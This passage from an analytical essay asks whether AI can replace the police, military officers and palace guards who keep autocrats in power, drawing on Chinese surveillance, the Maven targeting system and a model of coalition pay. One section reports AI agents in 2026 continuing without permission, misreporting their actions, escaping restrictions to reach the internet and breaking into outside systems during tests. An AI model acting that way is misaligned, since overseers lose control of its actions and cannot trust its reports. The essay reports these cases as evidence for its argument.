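The Chinese authorities have since become more ambitious. A researcher from the Ministry of Public Security told a meeting of police officers and technology companies that robots could reduce the need for street patrols (The New York Times, *China’s security state sells an AI dream*). An older Chinese police study estimated from data in Hangzhou that robots could make patrol resources go ten times as far (South China Morning Post, *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources 10 fold survey finds*). This was the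 police's own estimate, and China has kept most information about the number and performance of its robots secret. Weber (2025), in *China’s AI-Powered Surveillance State*, accepts that AI can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police, but argues that the public will remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials blunder.

AI surveillance can also create more work for enforcers. China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026) describes patents for AI systems that score people's risk to public order. One system would rate people as high-risk if they had no steady job for more than a year or stayed at home for a week or longer. If the police acted on these ratings, they would have to visit a great many harmless people. China Media Project cautions that the authorities may never fully deploy these systems.

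In the United States, AI increasingly influences whom the police stop, where they patrol and how they write reports, yet local forces are chronically short of staff. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) cites a survey in which about 75% of officers said that understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies. Dispatchers can use a camera to locate a suspect, but it can't replace the backup an officer may need to arrest him.

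AI can weaken enforcers' ability to refuse without removing them from their posts. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States and Britain to Russia and China, including Lavender, which Israel's military has used, and a Chinese policing platform. They found that human oversight often failed because the people using a system did not follow the rules for checking it. Their evidence comes from public sources about secretive programmes, so it has gaps. If officers approve whatever a system recommends, their superiors get much of the obedience they would expect from a machine.

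AI may also make enforcers easier to replace with other people, by enlarging the pool of possible recruits even when it can't do the whole job. At the same meeting, a company executive said that his firm was working with the police in ethnic-minority regions on software that could decipher more than 200 Chinese dialects and minority languages. Police who want to listen to such a community normally need officers who speak its language, many of whom will have grown up there. Software that translated well enough would let the state use outsiders with no relatives in the community. The executive was promoting his product, so his claim is weak evidence of how well it works.

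### Officers

The Maven Smart System, which the US military used in the 2026 war with Iran, shows how much staff work AI can now do. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and dozens of other sources, identifies possible targets and suggests how to strike them. According to a Savage Minds commentary, this work took thousands of people two decades ago and now takes a handful of operators. An official told Wired that the number of targets had risen from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day in the Iran war.

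These figures need caution because they come from an official of an agency that works on such intelligence, and Savage Minds reports them second-hand. A count of targets also does not show how many were correct or worth hitting. But even a much smaller increase would let a commander do without most of the people who used to search through images for him.

Maven is not fully autonomous, so a person still has to decide which targets to attack. Someone also has to choose the aims of the campaign, keep the troops willing to fight, and judge whether an ally or a subordinate is lying. The Pentagon has asked for $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in its 2027 budget, so it apparently expects machines to do more of the fighting, but somebody will still command them.

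Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives a reason to expect that armies will keep needing such people. He argues that machines and soldiers are often complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable, although discussions of military AI usually assume that machines will replace soldiers. Just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper, an army with 5,000 targets a day has a greater need for people who can tell which of them matter, and for people who maintain the data and repair the software.

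Lindsay also argues that AI has succeeded in business because of conditions that war lacks. Companies have plenty of data, can practise the same transaction millions of times, and can rely on courts to enforce their contracts. Wars are rare and confusing, and the enemy is trying to make the system fail. Lindsay revives an argument by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's planned missile defence system. Parnas believed that its designers could never test the software under realistic conditions, because nobody could know in advance what the enemy would do. He observed that military software usually becomes reliable only after programmers have repaired it in the field, and a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for this.

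Maven has helped find targets in several conflicts, which counts against Lindsay's joke that war at machine speed is always ten years away, at least for that task. American officers still run the campaigns, so Maven's use does not refute his claim that AI complements people.

His argument applies especially to coups, though he does not discuss them. Coups are rarer than wars, may last only a few hours, and come from people who know the regime's defences. A president could not realistically rehearse defending against one without teaching his officers how the machines would respond. If he replaced his generals with AI commanders, their first proper test might be a real coup, when his life would depend on them.

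AI is probably better suited to guarding a palace than to commanding a brigade. Lindsay expects armies to use AI mostly in orderly, predictable settings, and a palace has fixed walls, a known plan and a list of people who may enter. Palace guards are also unusually dangerous to a ruler because they are so close to him, so he might become much safer by automating this small and fairly simple part of his army. This is an inference from Lindsay's argument, and it assumes that the machines would obey.

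AI now replaces many of the analysts who work for officers and makes the operators of targeting systems more valuable, but it has not replaced commanders. It is less clear whether AI has made commanders easier to replace with less experienced people. A ruler's nephew using the targeting system Maven could find targets as quickly as a general could, but he might choose the wrong ones, and the brigade might not follow him.

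### Whether the stand-in obeys

A ruler who wanted to replace his officers with AI would need it to be competent and to stay within its orders. In 2026, several advanced AI agents did not stay within their orders.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was more capable than its predecessor and less likely to give up on a hard task. It was also more likely to continue without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it was less reliable in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits.

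A ruler would face the same difficulty. He wants a guard that keeps going when a crowd or a colonel tries to stop it or its radio breaks, but that stops when he has not authorised the next step. Inaccurate reports would be even more serious for him, because he would find out that the machine had exceeded its orders later than his enemies did.

In another case, an OpenAI research model in training got round restrictions that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. OpenAI then suspended tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Earlier in the year, its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face,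 which hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

These agents acted more like an officer who exceeds his orders to get a result than like a disloyal general, since they did not defect to a rival. A leader can punish an overzealous officer, but with an AI system he has to hope that further training will correct the fault without creating a new one.

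The cases come from tests and training at a few companies, so they don't show how often government systems exceed their orders. A state could restrict a system to a few actions, which would make it safer but less useful. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it and is trying to fix them, so later models may be more obedient. A government that uses AI agents without such precautions runs a greater risk. PYMNTS reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning trials of agents, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting one down.

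### When a threat to replace people is believable

If a president tells his thousand supporters that he can manage with a hundred of them and AI, they will take him seriously only if he would be better off doing it. In the earlier example, a president without AI keeps 89.0% of revenue each round, and one who alone commands the AI keeps 98.9%. The AI would have to be very reliable for this gain to be worth the risk. The limits below are new calculations, which assume that the AI costs nothing to run, that the president is as patient as his supporters (δ = 0.9), and that he loses everything if an AI failure removes him from office.

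| Who has the AI | Share of revenue he would keep | Highest acceptable risk of losing office through AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the president | 98.9% | About 1.2% per round |
| The president and his rivals | 89.9% | About 0.1% per round |

A real president already faces some risk from human supporters, so the limits apply roughly to any risk the machines add. If the machines protected him from coups, he could accept a higher failure rate from them.

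He would also have trouble checking whether his machines were below the limit. To be 95% confident that the risk was under 1.2% a round, he would need to see about 240 rounds without a failure. He could run that many tests in a simulated palace, but Parnas's objection applies, because nobody can simulate a plot that has not yet taken shape.

Because AI does not obey reliably, a colonel may think that no sensible ruler would replace him with it. He then has less reason to fear that the president will dismiss him, and he need not expect a rival to manage with a smaller coalition, so AI has changed little for him.

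Officers have to guess what their ruler believes about AI, and the ruler hears about it from people who sell it or hope for promotion. The National reports that the UAE will judge its government's performance partly by how fast it adopts AI, which gives officials a reason to exaggerate their success. A ruler who had heard only good news might dismiss officers he still needed, so officers could reasonably fear being replaced even by AI that cannot do their work.

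A threat to replace the colonel with another person is easier to believe, because it does not depend on an AI being obedient. An inexperienced but trusted nephew could take the post, use AI for advice, and reject any advice that went too far. The president would only have to believe that the nephew could do the job well enough with the software. But in the earlier example of a thousand supporters, even an unlimited pool of candidates would cut what the president pays them only from 11.0% of revenue to 10.0%. If each supporter then thought he had a 1.1% chance per round of losing his post to a newcomer, the extra pay needed to keep them all loyal would bring the bill back to 11.0%.

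There are signs of distrust among civil servants, though distrust is much weaker than disloyalty to a ruler. A critic in Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) objected to an "AI-enabled" restructuring of Britain's Department for Business and Trade, complaining that change was being made by stealth and arguing that staff should take part in reform rather than have it imposed on them. British civil servants can complain in print and join a union, but an officer in a dictatorship with the same worry would be wise to keep quiet. A lack of complaints from his army would therefore not show that its officers felt safe.
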